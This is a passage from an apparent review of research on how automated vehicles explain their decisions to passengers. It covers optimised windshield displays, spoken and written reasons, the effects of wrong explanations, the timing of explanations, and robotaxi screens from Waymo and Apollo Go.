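If people differ, each could have a display of their own. OptiCarVis, the system that Jansen and colleagues built, searches for one by showing a person different designs and asking for ratings. Its simulated windshield display can show seven elements:

- colours on detected road users and signs;
- icons for what each pedestrian is likely to do;
- lines for the predicted paths of other vehicles;
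- a line for the car's own planned path;
- outlines of cars hidden behind buildings;
- blue spheres where sensors outside the car extend its view;
- a panel with the speed, time and destination.

Each element can be on or off, which already allows 128 combinations. Nine more settings control size and transparency, for a total of 16. Testing every combination on people would be impossible, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. It works in a loop:

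1. The program proposes a design by choosing a value for each of the 16 settings.
2. The person watches a 33-second simulated ride with that design and rates perceived safety, trust, predictability, acceptance, appearance and mental workload.
3. The program converts the ratings to a common scale from −1 to 1, on which higher is always better, and updates a statistical model of this person's preferences.
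4. It uses the model to choose the next design, and the loop starts again.

The model is a Gaussian process. *ProVoice* (2026), which applies the same approach to an in-car voice assistant, explains that the model treats each goal as a smooth but unknown function of the settings, and estimates both the rating and the uncertainty of that estimate. "Smooth" means similar designs should get similar ratings. If someone has rated a path line at 40 and 60 per cent opacity, the model's prediction for 50 per cent is fairly certain, but its prediction for 10 per cent is much less so.

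The six goals can pull in different directions, so there may be no single best design. Take three invented designs rated on two goals, each from 0 to 1:

| Design | Trust | Ease of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each design rates higher than the others on either trust or ease, but lower on the other goal. Engineers call such designs Pareto-optimal, meaning no other tested design is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A design rated 0.4 for trust and 0.5 for ease would not qualify, because the sparse design is better on both.

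To decide what to try next, the program needs a single number for progress. On a graph with trust along one axis and ease along the other, each design covers a rectangle from zero to its two ratings. The sparse and full designs together cover an area of

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.39,

where the last term removes the overlap. Adding the medium design increases the area to 0.43. The program chooses the design with the largest expected increase, taking into account how unsure it is about the ratings. A design unlike anything the person has seen can therefore be worth trying, because it might turn out very well. With six goals the area becomes a six-dimensional volume, but the calculation follows the same principle.

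### What the optimiser achieved

Jansen and colleagues tested OptiCarVis online with 117 people in the United States, in six groups of 18 to 22. One group saw no graphics. Another saw the average of designs by eight specialists in car displays, and a third adjusted the 16 settings themselves. The other three groups used the optimiser, which started from random designs, the specialists' average or the person's own design. The starting point did not significantly affect the final ratings.

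The optimised designs scored better than the specialists' average:

| Average rating | Specialists' design | Optimised from random designs | Optimised from the specialists' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | −0.25 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.94 | 3.95 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.03 | 3.84 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.76 | 6.71 | 6.12 |

All the differences from the specialists' design are statistically significant. Acceptance and appearance did not differ significantly between the groups that saw graphics.

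Optimised displays did significantly better than no graphics only on predictability, where they scored 4.03 and 3.84 compared with 3.08. The specialists' design scored 3.10, almost the same as no graphics. Much of the optimiser's apparent success therefore comes from avoiding the harm of a poor display.

The researchers' analysis of the ratings also favours the optimiser. For each person who used it, they included the ratings of all that person's Pareto-optimal designs, which leaves out the designs that did worst. Ratings vary from one ride to the next even when nothing changes, so this selection inflates the optimiser's scores. If someone rated the same display 15 times and the variation were purely random, the best rating would be about 1.7 standard deviations above that person's average. The bias here should be smaller, because a design with a low trust rating can stay in the set by doing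 well on another goal. Several ratings from one person also aren't independent, so the differences look more certain than they are.

Practice may also have helped people in the optimiser groups, who watched the short route 10 to 15 times unless they gave perfect ratings and stopped early. The groups with no graphics or a fixed design had a single three-minute ride. A familiar street is more predictable and less demanding. Jansen and colleagues argue that a final ride on an unfamiliar route limited this problem.

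People who adjusted the settings themselves rarely turned anything off and preferred fairly opaque graphics, perhaps out of curiosity. They gave the ride an average safety rating of −0.70, compared with 0.74 to 1.32 in the optimised groups. Some of that gap comes from the biases above, but it is still a reason to be careful with the 2022 light-band result, because passengers who ask to see every road user may not feel better when they do.

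### What happened to other road users' predicted paths

Many elements were switched off in the optimised designs, most often when the optimiser had started from random designs. One participant felt more comfortable seeing less of what the car was "thinking". Another felt overwhelmed when people, vehicles and signs were all highlighted, while others liked seeing everything marked.

This doesn't clearly show whether people wanted to see other road users' predicted paths, which had raised workload in the 2022 video. Jansen and colleagues discuss the switched-off elements together, and people's final designs varied widely. One person found "the red jerky line and three blue lines" distracting, but those lines included the car's own planned path. The specialists largely agreed on whether to show other vehicles' paths but disagreed more about whether to show the car's own.

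An element may also have been switched off by chance. A random design leaves out each element half the time, and the optimiser had data from at most 15 rides to choose 16 settings. It could find a combination that a person liked without determining whether they would have liked it more with the predicted paths added.

OptiCarVis also has no setting for how many road users to mark. Turning on the colours marks every detected road user, and turning on the predicted paths shows every vehicle's path. The optimiser can make a crowded picture fainter or remove a whole layer, but it can't produce the design needed at the junction, which frames only the pedestrian who is holding up the turn. The settings would need to include a limit on the number of markers and a rule for choosing which road users to mark.

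### Three days with the optimiser

In the follow-up, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, 74 people went through the same procedure on the first day and took one more three-minute ride on each of the next two. The researchers randomly split those who saw graphics. For some, the optimiser made one further change a day based on their latest ratings, while the rest kept their first-day design. Ratings in the group with continued optimisation improved:

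| Average rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Without further optimisation, perceived safety barely changed, and people found their display less useful and less attractive as the days went on.

Averaged over the three days, the group with continued optimisation gave better ratings on every goal. But that average includes the first day, before the researchers treated the groups differently, so a fairer test is whether the gap grew afterwards. It grew significantly for workload, perceived safety, usefulness, satisfaction and appearance, but not for trust or for predictability, the goal closest to understanding.

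It would also be surprising if only two further adjustments produced such gains. Most of the improvement in workload and safety came between the first and second days, which the researchers attribute partly to novelty and repeated exposure. A changing display may also hold people's interest better than a fixed one. Comparing optimised changes with random ones would separate these explanations.

The follow-up can't show which elements people kept, because the records of their daily designs are incomplete. The surviving records suggest that people's designs did not converge on one. Clutter was still a problem when several elements were on at once.

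### Better ratings without better understanding

Every goal in OptiCarVis is a rating, so the optimiser searches for displays that people rate highly, whether or not they understand the car. The predictability rating comes closest to measuring understanding, but a passenger who has misread the scene can still give a high rating. Similarly, among people who saw Lindemann and colleagues' graphics, feeling well informed did not predict test scores.

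A particular concern is that optimising for high trust ratings could favour displays that hide the software's mistakes. The simulated software in OptiCarVis marked every relevant object correctly, so a display that raised trust did no harm. If the software often missed cyclists, the same optimiser would still search for the display that made people trust it most. That display might well have no markers, because people can see the mistake when a cyclist is left unmarked.

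People's preferences can also conflict with their performance. Haeuslschmid (2019) compared head-up display layouts that drivers had personalised with a single layout designed for attention. The drivers wanted personalisation and disagreed about what to show and where, but they responded more slowly with their own layouts. They were driving a simulator, so the result applies more directly to supervising drivers, who may have to respond quickly, than to passengers. Displays for supervising drivers should therefore not depend on ratings alone.

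The case for relying on ratings is stronger for passengers. Someone who will never have to take over may care more about feeling at ease than about knowing exactly why the car stopped, and passengers are the best judges of whether they feel at ease. But a display that suits one passenger may not suit another, which becomes a problem when strangers share a taxi and its windshield display.

Designers could keep the optimiser but improve its goal by also counting how often passengers can correctly say, after some rides, which road user the car was waiting for. One person's answers would provide little information, because each is only right or wrong and a guess between four options is correct a quarter of the time. Pooling answers from many passengers would help, although even with 100 people per design the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The optimiser could then use the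 pooled answers to choose how many road users to mark in a given kind of scene, and leave colours, sizes and transparency to each passenger's taste.

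## Experiments and interviews on spoken and written reasons

When a display only puts a frame around a pedestrian, the passenger must infer that the car is braking for that person. The words "braking because a pedestrian is crossing" state the reason. Words can also express conditions that are hard to draw, such as "turning once the cyclist has passed". This should help most when a decision depends on several road users.

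Words also have drawbacks. A listener has to wait for the end of a sentence, while a viewer can take in three frames at a glance. If two cyclists are in view, "the cyclist" doesn't show which one is meant.

### What the car is doing and why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared telling people what a car is doing with telling them why. They put 64 students in a driving simulator for about half an hour. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically when something such as a jaywalker or debris appeared in the road. About a second before the car braked, a voice gave one of three messages:

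- the action: "Car is braking";
- the reason: "Obstacle ahead";
- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

A fourth group heard no message. Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, gave the car an average total of 24.3 out of 40 for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, compared with 21.4 from the other students. These ratings were the experiment's closest measure of trust.

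The combined message made students feel the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, while the reason alone made them feel best. Koo and colleagues suspect that the combined message overloaded people, but they didn't measure workload. The message's length may also have mattered. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second, so it ended before the car braked. The combined message takes nearly three seconds, so students were still listening when the car braked.

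Yet the students who heard the combined message drove most safely by one measure, running over the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only the action. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. The evidence for safer driving is fairly weak, though, because the messages had no significant effect on the other five measures, including collisions. With six independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

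Passengers may react differently to a combined message, because they have no driving to do. *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with 17 American drivers who had watched three short videos of automated rides. Five heard only the car's action, such as "Rerouting", five heard only the reason, such as "Severe accident ahead", and five heard both. The other two heard no message, and one compared the ride to being kidnapped.

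All five people who heard both the action and the reason were positive about the explanations, and two found they saved mental effort. Four of the five who heard only the action had to work harder to make sense of the ride. Those who heard only the reason liked knowing it, but two pointed out that the same reason could lead to different actions. At the junction, for example, the vehicle could either wait or turn quickly after the message "cyclist approaching".

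However, three of the people who heard both warned that so much information could be overwhelming in demanding places such as dense city traffic, where several road users are most likely to affect a decision. Some participants wanted more detail, such as how a new route would change the arrival time or whether the car was prioritizing safety or speed. Five people heard each version, and nobody heard more than one, so the interviews can suggest why people like or dislike a kind of explanation but can't show which kind works best.

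### Exact and vague wording

A message can give the true reason for a decision and still describe the road user wrongly. "Stopping for a vehicle" is correct for a car, a van or a motorbike, but "stopping for a van" is correct only for a van. More specific wording therefore reveals more recognition errors.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested whether passengers are better off hearing exact explanations than vague ones. At the University of Oxford, 39 people wore virtual-reality headsets for three automated drives of about four minutes each. A voice announced what was ahead and why the car was stopping, moving off or changing lanes. In one drive the voice used vague wording, calling pedestrians "road users", everything from bicycles to cars a "vehicle", and a red light a "traffic sign". The other two drives used exact wording but included errors,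 such as calling a car a van. One drive had an error in 1 of its 22 explanations, and the other had errors in 12 of 24.

The researchers put the errors into the explanations themselves, so the car drove correctly every time. The averages were:

| Rating or response | Vague | Exact, 1 of 22 wrong | Exact, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
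| Wish to take control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Times a person pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made people significantly more anxious than either of the other drives did, and made them feel less safe than exact wording with one error. People felt about as safe and as anxious with one-error exact wording as with vague wording, but their comments more clearly favoured the exact wording. Ten people described it as plausible, compared with two for the vague wording, which six people found unintelligible. One person wanted to hear that the traffic light was red or green, not just about a "traffic sign".

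The wish to take control is harder to interpret. In an earlier report, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) covered only the vague drive and the nearly correct one, and concluded that exact wording made people want to take over. In the later analysis of all three drives, the only significant difference was between the vague drive and the one with frequent errors. So there is no firm evidence that exact wording that is mostly right makes passengers want to take control.

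With vague wording, passengers would feel just as safe in a car that misidentified half the objects it detected, which makes such wording attractive to manufacturers. It might also spare passengers needless worry if the errors never affect the driving. But a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may also predict the wrong speed, and vague wording would hide the mistake from passengers.

Vague wording is also more ambiguous when there are several road users. "Stopping for a road user" is clear enough on a quiet street with one pedestrian, but at the junction it could mean the oncoming driver, the cyclist or the pedestrian. Exact wording removes this ambiguity, but the more people an explanation names, the more likely it is to be wrong. If the software misidentifies 5 per cent of road users, and its errors are independent, an explanation that names one person is wrong 5 per cent of the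 time, and one that names three is wrong 14 per cent of the time.

### Wrong explanations of correct driving

A wrong explanation can also damage people's opinion of the driving itself. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed this with 232 people in the United States, who watched simulated rides online. They were 24 years old on average, and about three-quarters were women. Each person saw nine scenes, three times each, with explanations that they could both hear and read on the dashboard:

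- an accurate explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road";
- the right action with a wrong reason, such as "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road";
- a wrong action and a wrong reason, such as "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

The car drove identically in all three versions of a scene. After each video, people rated the car on scales from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on it or drive themselves in that situation:

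| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between versions are statistically significant. Confidence was 0.45 points lower after a wrong action that would have caused a crash if the car had really done it than after a harmless wrong action.

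Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that mistakes in the explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the driving hadn't changed. The reaction is reasonable if people treat an explanation as evidence of what the car has recognised, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may drive well this time and badly the next. The inference would be unfair only if a separate program produced the explanation and made the mistake itself, and a passenger can't tell whether that happened.

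People saw each scene with all three explanations and could compare them, which probably made the errors especially noticeable. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. The errors didn't change people's general trust in automated vehicles, but they left people feeling that they understood such vehicles' decisions less well than before.

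#### How danger and difficulty changed the effect

People also rated how risky each scene was and how difficult it would be to drive in, from 0 to 10. Confidence was 0.22 points lower for each extra point of average risk. Difficulty had no significant overall effect on confidence, but people were more willing to rely on the car in difficult scenes, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves.

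A wrong reason lowered confidence by about 1.5 points overall, but this drop shrank by 0.27 points for each extra point of risk, possibly because people already had little confidence in the car in dangerous scenes. The drop seemed to grow by 0.21 points for each extra point of difficulty, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. When the action was wrong as well, neither risk nor difficulty changed the drop in confidence.

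These opposite effects are hard to separate because the analysis covered only 24 scenes, and the more difficult scenes also tended to be riskier.

The difficulty rating doesn't show whether errors matter more when several road users are involved, because it was a single overall judgement and Kaufman and colleagues neither varied nor counted the road users. Some scenes involved several, such as a left turn at a busy junction or two vehicles about to collide ahead, but others were difficult for unrelated reasons, such as a flat tyre or a wet motorway. Researchers could count the road users in the existing videos and check whether the number predicts the drop in confidence.

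More road users might even make the drop in confidence smaller, because errors would be harder to notice. If the only person in the road is a pedestrian, anyone can tell that "a cyclist is crossing" is wrong. At the junction, where a cyclist and a pedestrian are both in view, a passenger would probably believe either explanation. A wrong reason could then misinform passengers without lowering their confidence.

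Kaufman and colleagues tested only immediate causes, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. They suggest also studying underlying causes, such as an obstacle on the pavement that forces the pedestrian into the road. At the junction, the pedestrian who stays on the kerb is the underlying cause, because they make the oncoming driver stop.

### The questions people ask

In most experiments, researchers decide in advance what people will hear. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six half-minute videos and let them type their own questions to the car. A researcher secretly wrote the replies. The videos were recordings of human drivers, but the participants thought they were watching an automated car.

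They asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To rebuild trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| To test their own explanation of an event | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
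| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| To learn about the surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

Two of the six videos showed crashes and two showed near-crashes, so these shares don't apply to an ordinary ride. When nothing went wrong, people had few questions or none, so a passenger may not need an explanation for most of a journey.

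The car can answer some of these questions from the map or the speed limit alone, but others involve several parts of the software. One person asked, "Why did you think the car was going to hit you?" A full answer would have to draw on detection, prediction and planning, so a program that explains only the planner's choice would leave part of the question unanswered. Molaei and colleagues found that people treated the car as one system and often asked questions that could not be answered from any single part, whereas most explanation methods deal with one model at a time.

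People asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one, and the answers could reveal a second road user. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and was told that it had to move because a vehicle behind was too close. The participant learned that another car was approaching in the right lane only after asking why the car hadn't moved right instead. Both answers were short, and the participant controlled how much detail to hear.

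### The left turn in words

None of these studies compared explanations that name one, two or three road users in the same scene. The following example uses invented sentences and timings that nobody has tested on passengers.

The automated car is waiting to turn left. The oncoming car will clear its path in three seconds, the cyclist in five and the pedestrian in eight. A voice could explain the wait in several ways:

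| Explanation | Words | Time to hear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waiting for the pedestrian." | 4 | 1.6 seconds | True for the whole wait, but leaves out two road users who are also in the way |
| "Waiting for the cyclist, then the pedestrian." | 7 | 2.8 seconds | True when the sentence ends, but leaves out the oncoming car |
| "Waiting because the oncoming car and the cyclist are going straight on and the pedestrian is crossing." | 17 | 6.8 seconds | Complete at first, but the oncoming car and the cyclist have gone before the sentence ends |

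The full explanation is the most accurate at first, but events make it the least accurate by the time the passenger has heard it. It also mentions the pedestrian last, even though the pedestrian determines how long the car waits. The shortest explanation lets the passenger predict when the car will go, but it fails if the pedestrian turns back after two seconds, because the car then keeps waiting for the cyclist and has to give a new message.

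Naming one road user works less well once the car starts to turn, because the car can go only if the oncoming car, the cyclist and the pedestrian all leave room. "The oncoming car is letting us turn" takes 2.8 seconds to hear, and a passenger would probably accept it, but it omits the other two. Adding "because the pedestrian is waiting" explains why the oncoming driver stopped, but the full sentence then takes 4.8 seconds, longer than the four-second turn. Naming all three, as in "Turning now because the oncoming car and the cyclist are stopping and the pedestrian is waiting", takes 6.4 seconds.

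A display could mark all three road users while the voice gives only the main reason. Four people in the 2025 interviews wanted speech and visuals together, but others found sounds and pictures together too much in busy surroundings, so the combination would need testing in the busy scenes it is meant for.

### Before the action, afterwards or on request

An explanation before the action prepares the passenger for it. Du, Haspiel and colleagues, in *Look who's talking now*, tested this in 2019 with 32 people in a simulator of a car that never needed them to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. The drives differed in what the car's voice did:

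- It gave no explanation.
- It explained seven seconds before acting, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- It explained within a second after acting, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- It explained and asked for permission, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?"

People rated the car that explained before acting significantly higher on trust than all three alternatives. Explaining afterwards did not raise trust compared with silence. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives. When people ranked the drives by trust, asking permission did about as well as explaining beforehand, but they considered the car that asked less intelligent.

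Du and colleagues paired each kind of explanation with a different set of events, so some of the difference in trust may come from the events rather than the timing. The car that explained beforehand met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the car that explained afterwards met a truck that stopped abruptly. *What and When to Explain?* examined timing on real roads.

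Explaining seven seconds ahead is also harder with several road users. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in that time, and the automated car would have to predict what all three road users will do before announcing the left turn. If each prediction is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. In about a quarter of cases, the car would announce a turn and then keep waiting, and a wrong action was the most damaging error in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The car can avoid this problem by stating a condition, such as "Turning when the pedestrian has crossed". This remains true if the pedestrian slows down, though the car must still be right about whom it is waiting for.

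Explanations on request don't interrupt passengers who aren't interested, but people may not know what to ask. In their second study, Molaei and colleagues showed 83 people six videos of crashes and near-crashes and then tested their understanding with a multiple-choice quiz. One group saw only the videos. The others could also read a written account, put questions to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, or do both. The median scores were:

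| What people received after each video | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7 |
| Answers to their own questions | 58.3 |
| A written account | 65.1 |
| A written account and answers to their questions | 65.1 |

Being able to ask a chatbot questions did not significantly improve understanding, with or without the written account. Wrong answers do not explain this, since about 95 per cent of the chatbot's answers about the scenes were correct. But only 42 per cent of the questions from people without the written account were about the scene, and most of the rest were about automated vehicles in general.

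The quiz favoured the written account because the researchers based both on the same expert notes. Reading a paragraph after a video is also easier than following one during a ride. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on passengers' questions alone, because passengers won't ask about a cyclist they didn't notice.

A sensible compromise for passengers would be to give a short reason unprompted and more detail on request. The lane-change conversation shows how follow-up questions can bring a second road user into the explanation without making the first answer longer. Details that take too long to hear during a four-second turn could wait until afterwards, when the explanation can also include what everyone did. *Explainability in Automated Driving*, which draws on observations in real vehicles and interviews after the drives, similarly proposes adapting explanations to the urgency of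 the situation and the user's expertise.

A supervising driver can't wait for details or ask for them. If the car is about to turn across a cyclist it hasn't detected, the most useful message is one that tells the driver about the turn early enough to brake. "Turning left now" takes just over a second to hear, and a driver who can see the cyclist doesn't need to hear the reason first.

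## Road tests and the screens in robotaxis today

Most of the experiments described so far used videos or simulators. Researchers have also tested a few displays on real roads, and robotaxi companies have shown theirs to paying passengers.

### Windshield graphics in a moving car

For *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Gwangbin Kim and colleagues tested windshield graphics on passengers in real vehicles. They used mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the actual surroundings. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that one of the researchers directs, describes three displays:

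- a perception display, which picked out objects such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians;
- an attention display, which laid a heat map over hazardous areas, using a neural network that had learned from data on car crashes;
- a combination of the two.

Each display either stayed on or appeared only when there was a risk, which makes six versions. CSAIL counts seven, so the seventh was presumably a ride without graphics.

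The perception display improved passengers' trust, situation awareness and sense of safety without adding to their mental workload. According to CSAIL, passengers were also less anxious when this display stayed on for the whole ride. The combined display made them more confident in the car's decisions when it appeared only occasionally. The researchers suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly if passengers are overwhelmed with information.

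The benefit of showing detections, found in several simulator experiments, therefore also appears on real roads. However, the displays did not show the car's planned path or other road users' predicted paths, so it is still unknown whether predicted paths would raise workload on the road as they did in the video of Ulm.

Risk is a sensible trigger for a display in a near-miss, but it suits the junction poorly. A car waiting to turn left is in little danger because it is waiting, so a display that responds only to danger could stay off while the passenger wonders why the car isn't moving. The length of the wait would be a better trigger at the junction.

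### Whether passengers need to know why

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, conclude from this research that passengers need to understand what the vehicle is doing rather than why. They base this partly on the finding that showing what the vehicle perceives worked better than heat maps.

A heat map explains a car's decision poorly, though. The one in the 2023 test came from a network trained on crashes, and it marked where danger might be, not whom the car was waiting for. At the junction, the hottest area could cover the oncoming car and the cyclist even though the car is waiting for the pedestrian. The weak results for heat maps therefore don't show that the words "waiting for the pedestrian" would also fail.

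Kim and Kim's road tests use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person drives and the passengers are meant to believe that the car is driving itself. This also limits what such tests can show about reasons, because the hidden driver decides each manoeuvre and no display has access to that person's real reasons.

### What a hidden driver can't imitate

In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) defend the hidden-driver method by citing a study by Pai and colleagues, which found no significant difference in how participants perceived a hidden driver and real automation. They also say the method requires different hidden drivers to drive alike, each driver to drive the same way in every session, and passengers to be convinced that the car is driving itself.

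These requirements are harder to meet in traffic with several road users, because the driver has to negotiate with whoever is there. Deng and He (2026) argue in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* that hidden drivers can't faithfully reproduce how robotaxis drive. In their interviews, robotaxi riders in China described cars that kept letting others go, braked hard when somebody changed lanes, and hesitated until another vehicle cut in. A human driver at a junction would probably find a gap sooner, so tests with hidden drivers may contain too few of the long, puzzling waits that most need explaining.

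For *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues recorded when passengers wanted explanations during real drives, along with data on the surroundings, the car's movement and the passengers' bodily signals. A computer model that predicted the requests relied mainly on the movement and the bodily signals. Passengers seem to want an explanation more when they feel the car do something than when the street is busy. However, the model was preliminary, and a street scene is much harder to reduce to numbers than a car's movement, so the model may have missed the effect of complicated traffic.

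Other tests in real vehicles had similar results to the 2023 test. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites research in which displaying detections and the planned path made rides more useful and more pleasant.

### What Waymo's screens show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, showed reporters its passenger screens in 2017. *Here's the First Look Inside Waymo's Self-Driving Minivans* (Korosec, 2017) describes two screens, attached to the backs of the front headrests, on which pedestrians and cyclists stood out and buildings were faint. When the car stopped for a pedestrian about to cross, the screen lit up the crosswalk and displayed "yielding to pedestrians". Before a right turn, the picture swung to the left to show that the car was checking for traffic.

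Two years later, Waymo explained the principle in a blog post. The screen always showed a simplified view of what the sensors detected, and a short message appeared when needed, such as during an unusually long stop. The 2023 road test later gave some support to this approach, because passengers benefited from seeing detections constantly and the fuller display only occasionally.

Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the same period with Waymo's head of user experience, Ryan Powell, gives the details:

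| Item | How the screen showed it |
|---|---|
| The car's own planned path | A green path |
| Other vehicles | Flat blue rectangles |
| Cyclists | Moving figures made of laser points, with a blue underline |
| Pedestrians | Moving figures made of laser points, with a white underline |
| Buildings | Dimmed shapes |
| Reasons for a stop | A message in the lower part of the screen |

Neither Powell nor Korosec describes any predicted paths for other road users.

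Powell explained that riders think other people are the most important thing for the car to notice, and that they liked seeing arms and legs move. The screen therefore emphasizes what passengers care about, which may differ from what is holding up the car. At the junction, this screen would draw the cyclist and the pedestrian in detail and the oncoming car as a plain rectangle, even if the oncoming car were the only reason for the wait. The message would then have to correct the impression that the robotaxi is waiting for the cyclist or the pedestrian.

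Waymo had also tried drawing vehicles with laser points. The laser reaches only the sides that face the car, so the vehicles looked half finished, and the company worried that riders would doubt the technology. Complete rectangles are a fair replacement, because detection software estimates a vehicle's full size from the visible part. But a company that judges drawings by how confident they make riders feel could use the same reasoning to justify hiding real errors.

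The car also used sound. If it braked suddenly for something the passenger couldn't see, a sound drew attention to a message on the screen. This would help when a building hides traffic from the passenger. Riders with impaired vision could turn on extra voice feedback, for example to hear which intersection they were crossing. *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, a 2025 study, used focus groups in a moving vehicle to discuss non-visual interfaces with blind and low-vision passengers. A spoken reason has to convey more to these passengers than to others, because they can't use the picture to find out who else is at the junction.

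All this is the company's account of its own product. Powell mentions testing designs with riders, but gives no figures on whether they understood the car's decisions.

### The 2026 redesign

Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, published in July 2026, describes what the company calls its first major redesign of the screens in years. Its new vehicle, the Ojai, has three screens, and what they show depends on which seats are occupied. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other two screens may show a simpler trip status or a media player. Varying the display by seat could also help when strangers share a taxi but want different amounts of information.

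A new setting called Calm Mode dims the rider's screen and shows only minimal trip information. This suits the uneventful parts of a ride, but a rider who looks up after a sudden stop needs more information. Ideally, the screen should then automatically show why the car stopped.

Waymo's 2026 announcement covers trip information, music and cabin controls. It doesn't mention the view of surrounding traffic or the messages about stops, though Waymo may well have kept both. The company now presents its screens mainly as a way to relax, whereas in 2019 its main emphasis was on earning trust in the driving.

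The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini, which can change the temperature, answer general questions and pass on a request to pull over. It runs separately from the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data. If a passenger asks why the car is waiting at the junction, the assistant can't use those data to tell whether it is waiting for the oncoming car, the cyclist or the pedestrian. At best it can list the usual reasons Waymo's cars wait.

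One argument for this separation is that an assistant with only a rough summary of the scene might name the wrong road user. But passengers may not know that the assistant lacks the data, and they can easily mistake a general answer for a specific one. The separation also rules out the kind of follow-up question that brought a second car into the explanation in Molaei and colleagues' study. Giving the assistant the planner's list of the road users the car is yielding to would be safer than letting it guess from the surroundings.

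### One line for several road users

The message "Yielding to pedestrians" is equally accurate for two pedestrians or ten, and the lit crosswalk shows where they are. The car's decision is harder to convey when different kinds of road users block it, as at the junction.

Suppose again that the oncoming car will clear the path in three seconds, the cyclist in five and the pedestrian in eight. Unlike a spoken sentence, a line on a screen can change at any moment, so a designer could choose between two rules:

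| Rule | What the line shows |
|---|---|
| Name whoever will clear last | "Waiting for pedestrian" for eight seconds |
| Name whoever will clear next | "Waiting for oncoming car" for three seconds, "Waiting for cyclist" for two, then "Waiting for pedestrian" for three |

Every line in the table is true while it is on the screen, but the second rule can make the wait seem nearly over when someone else is still in the way. The first rule avoids this but depends on the car correctly predicting who will take longest. Nobody appears to have tested either rule on passengers.

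Deng and He report a stop that neither rule would have explained. A rider's car from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, had reached a turn when another robotaxi arrived from the opposite side. Both cars stopped, and the rider remembered neither moving for ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing "there is a car ahead".

The message was true, and it passes the remove-one test, because this robotaxi could presumably have gone if the other one hadn't been there. But it suggests that the other car will leave without help, when that car was probably waiting too. The rider guessed that the other car's screen showed the same message. If so, each car was waiting because the other was, and a message that names one road user can't express that. "Both cars are waiting for each other" would, but the car can show it only if its software detects the standoff. That message would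 also tell the passenger that waiting longer may not help and that it is time to call support.

### What riders in China wanted to know

Deng and He interviewed 18 people in late 2025, of whom 16 had used Apollo Go, and took 22 robotaxi rides themselves. Some riders found parts of the display reassuring. One liked zooming in on the map and seeing a red icon for roadworks. But the explanations were basic. The same rider said the car sometimes announced that the traffic situation was "a bit complex", always in the same words.

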